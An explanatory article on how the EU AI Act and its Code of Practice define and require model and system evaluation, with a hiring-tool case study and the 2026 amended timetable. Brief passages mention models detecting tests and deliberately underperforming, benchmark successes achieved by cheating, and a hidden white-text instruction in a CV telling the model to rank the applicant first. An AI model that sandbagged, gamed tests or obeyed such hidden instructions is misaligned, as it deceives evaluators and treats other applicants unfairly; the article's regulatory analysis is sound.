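Article 3 does not define "AI model", although the definition of a general-purpose model depends on that term. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, partly explains it by describing models as essential components of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission applies this in its answers to common questions, where it classifies AI agents as typically AI systems because they usually have some form of interface. By the same reasoning, testing a model by running it requires an AI system, as it does under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions.

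The Act doesn't always keep to this boundary. It defines training data as data for fitting the learnable parameters of an "AI system", but those parameters belong to the model. It also uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense rather than NIST's sense. Article 3 doesn't define evaluation, accuracy or robustness, although the duties depend on all three.

### Two sets of duties

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must perform "model evaluation" only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with effects that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's code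 of practice on these duties was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them.

High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, including systems for recruitment. Their providers have different duties:

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The model's provider | The system's provider |
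| Duty | Perform "model evaluation", including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Test the system (Article 9) and reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Purpose | Identify and reduce systemic risks | Choose measures against risks, and ensure consistent performance for the intended purpose |
| Basis of the test | Standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | Metrics and thresholds that the provider defines beforehand |

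The right-hand column is close to what Australia's 2024 glossary called system evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 9* page states that the thresholds must be "probabilistic" and appropriate to the intended purpose. For example, a maker of hiring tools might require its tool to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 85% of applications. The Act doesn't set this number, so the provider has to choose one and be able to defend it. Article 9 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but assessing those is much narrower than searching for abilities nobody has thought of.

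The duties for systems also cover the model inside them. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must, where appropriate, guard against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to make the model err. A firm that rents a finished model over the internet can test how it handles such inputs but has almost no way to check for tampering. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the rules on these subjects for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

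### What counts as "model evaluation"

Article 55 doesn't specify which properties of a model to evaluate. Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard (a European standard that the Commission has requested) is available. The Commission released the current code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

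The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its evaluation requirements in a chapter on safety and security. Signatories must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what the model's configuration and surroundings make possible, for example through a command line or internet access. Effects could include how much more criminals can do with the model's help. Because of the "and/or", a single evaluation need not cover all four.

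Signatories must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviours, emergent properties and the limits of the model's capabilities. The legal term "model evaluation" therefore covers much of what Australia calls capability evaluation, including the search for unplanned abilities.

The two terms still differ in scope. The Code covers propensities and effects, which the Australian definition doesn't mention, but it addresses only systemic risks. If the hospital's assistant could forge a single doctor's prescription requests, that would matter a great deal to the hospital but would probably not be a systemic risk.

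The Code avoids the contradiction in the Australian definition because its glossary defines model evaluation only as a technique for assessing systemic risk, without requiring specific criteria. There is still some tension with Article 55, which requires "standardised protocols and tools", because a protocol can set the conditions of an open-ended search but can't specify in advance what a tester does after a surprising reply.

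"Model" also has an unusually wide meaning in the Code. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but it treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model. Sun and colleagues would count added tools as part of the system. Signatories must also consider the software that they can reasonably foresee others building around the model. A "model evaluation" under the Code can therefore test a complete agent.

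### Validity and elicitation under the Code

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires a full evaluation to have three qualities. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Signatories can support this with large samples, checks of the logs and measures to keep test data out of training. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. For example, a signatory that used a simulated network without active defenders could document that difference from a real network. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

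Elicitation must be at least "state-of-the-art". It must minimize the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by detecting the test and deliberately underperforming. Signatories must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the model's expected use, including the tools and software it will probably have.

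These two requirements may call for separate tests, because a hiring firm would keep the safeguards that a criminal group would try to remove. In their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, signatories must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the underlying model when its capabilities are fully elicited.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practice of eight AI developers with these requirements. The methods it records include using flexible token limits in hacking tests and scoring a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

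Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well. They can go without if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. Evaluation teams need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Quick checks during development don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

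The report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samples this small can miss rare problems. If 4.8% of logs contained a success achieved by cheating, as in one of NIST's internal benchmarks, five random samples would include none of them 78% of the time (0.952⁵ ≈ 0.78). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and signatories must also supply any logs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

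### A hiring tool on another company's model

Suppose a firm rents a large language model with systemic risk and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer then buys the tool. The Act calls the employer a deployer and the tool's maker a downstream provider. The work divides like this:

| | What it evaluates | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, for systemic risks | Information about the model's capabilities and limits, to the tool maker |
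| Tool maker | The whole tool, for ranking applicants | Accuracy levels and instructions for use, to the employer |
| Employer | The tool's operation, by monitoring it in use | Risks and serious incidents, to the tool maker |

The developer doesn't have to give the tool maker everything it learns. In the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025), signatories commit to giving relevant information to firms that intend to build on their model. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the minimum list for these firms (Annex XII) includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and facts about its training data, but not evaluation results. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the fuller documentation, with those results, goes to the AI Office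 or national authorities on request.

Both companies could do their work properly and still miss unfair treatment of some applicants. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" among the model propensities that can be sources of systemic risk, but the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer might examine bias in general and reasonably decide that the ranking of job applicants is outside its systemic-risk assessment. Even if it tested such rankings, it wouldn't have the tool maker's prompts or the employer's applicants.

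The tool maker might test its product on 1,000 old applications. The tool agrees with the recruiters on 900 of them, or 90%, and passes the 85% threshold. But it agrees on only 30 of the 50 applicants with a career break, or 60%. The tool maker won't notice this unless it checks that group separately. If most of those applicants are women who took parental leave, the tool could be discriminating by sex without receiving data on applicants' sex.

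The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to also give model providers and deployers a limited permission to process sensitive personal data for this purpose, where strictly necessary. The developer and the employer could therefore help look for biases, but the permission doesn't require them to.

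Updates create another gap, because a newer version of the model that is no more capable in the risky areas may qualify as "similarly safe or safer" and need no new outside evaluation. One condition is that its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the old version's, within a negligible margin. A lower score is reassuring about systemic risk, but a less capable model might be worse at ranking applicants, and the tool maker's 90% would come from a version that is no longer in use.

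An applicant could also use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank them first. The tool maker might assume that the developer has trained the model to ignore such instructions, while the developer assumes that tool makers filter the documents. Article 15 makes the tool maker responsible for the tool's resistance to this kind of manipulation, so it would be unwise for the tool maker to rely on the developer's training.

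A contract can close much of the gap between the two companies. Article 25 of the Act as adopted requires a provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The tool maker should ask for advance notice of model changes, a fixed version while it repeats its tests, and any results on bias or hidden instructions. If the tool maker chose a smaller model without systemic risk, Article 55 wouldn't apply, and it would probably have to do more of the testing itself.

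### When the duties apply

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models due to start six days later. As amended in July 2026, the timetable is:

| Date | What applies |
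|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including model evaluation |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties for newer models |
| 2027 | Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 15 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 9 and 15 for high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I |

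The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls the new schedule for high-risk systems the most important practical change. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both later dates. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for existing general-purpose models.

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can do so when a provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, request access through an API or to the source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

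According to the amending regulation, one reason for the changes was that delays in preparing standards for high-risk systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. An ordinary European standard doesn't have this effect, so CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 25059, with its definition of functional correctness, would not by itself settle what Article 15 requires.

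Under the timetable, the developer's duty to evaluate the hiring tool's model is enforceable well before the tool maker's duty to test the product. Laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to both the tool maker and the employer. But an employer that buys the tool in early 2027 can't count on the testing that Articles 9 and 15 will require from December, so it should require the test results as a condition of purchase.
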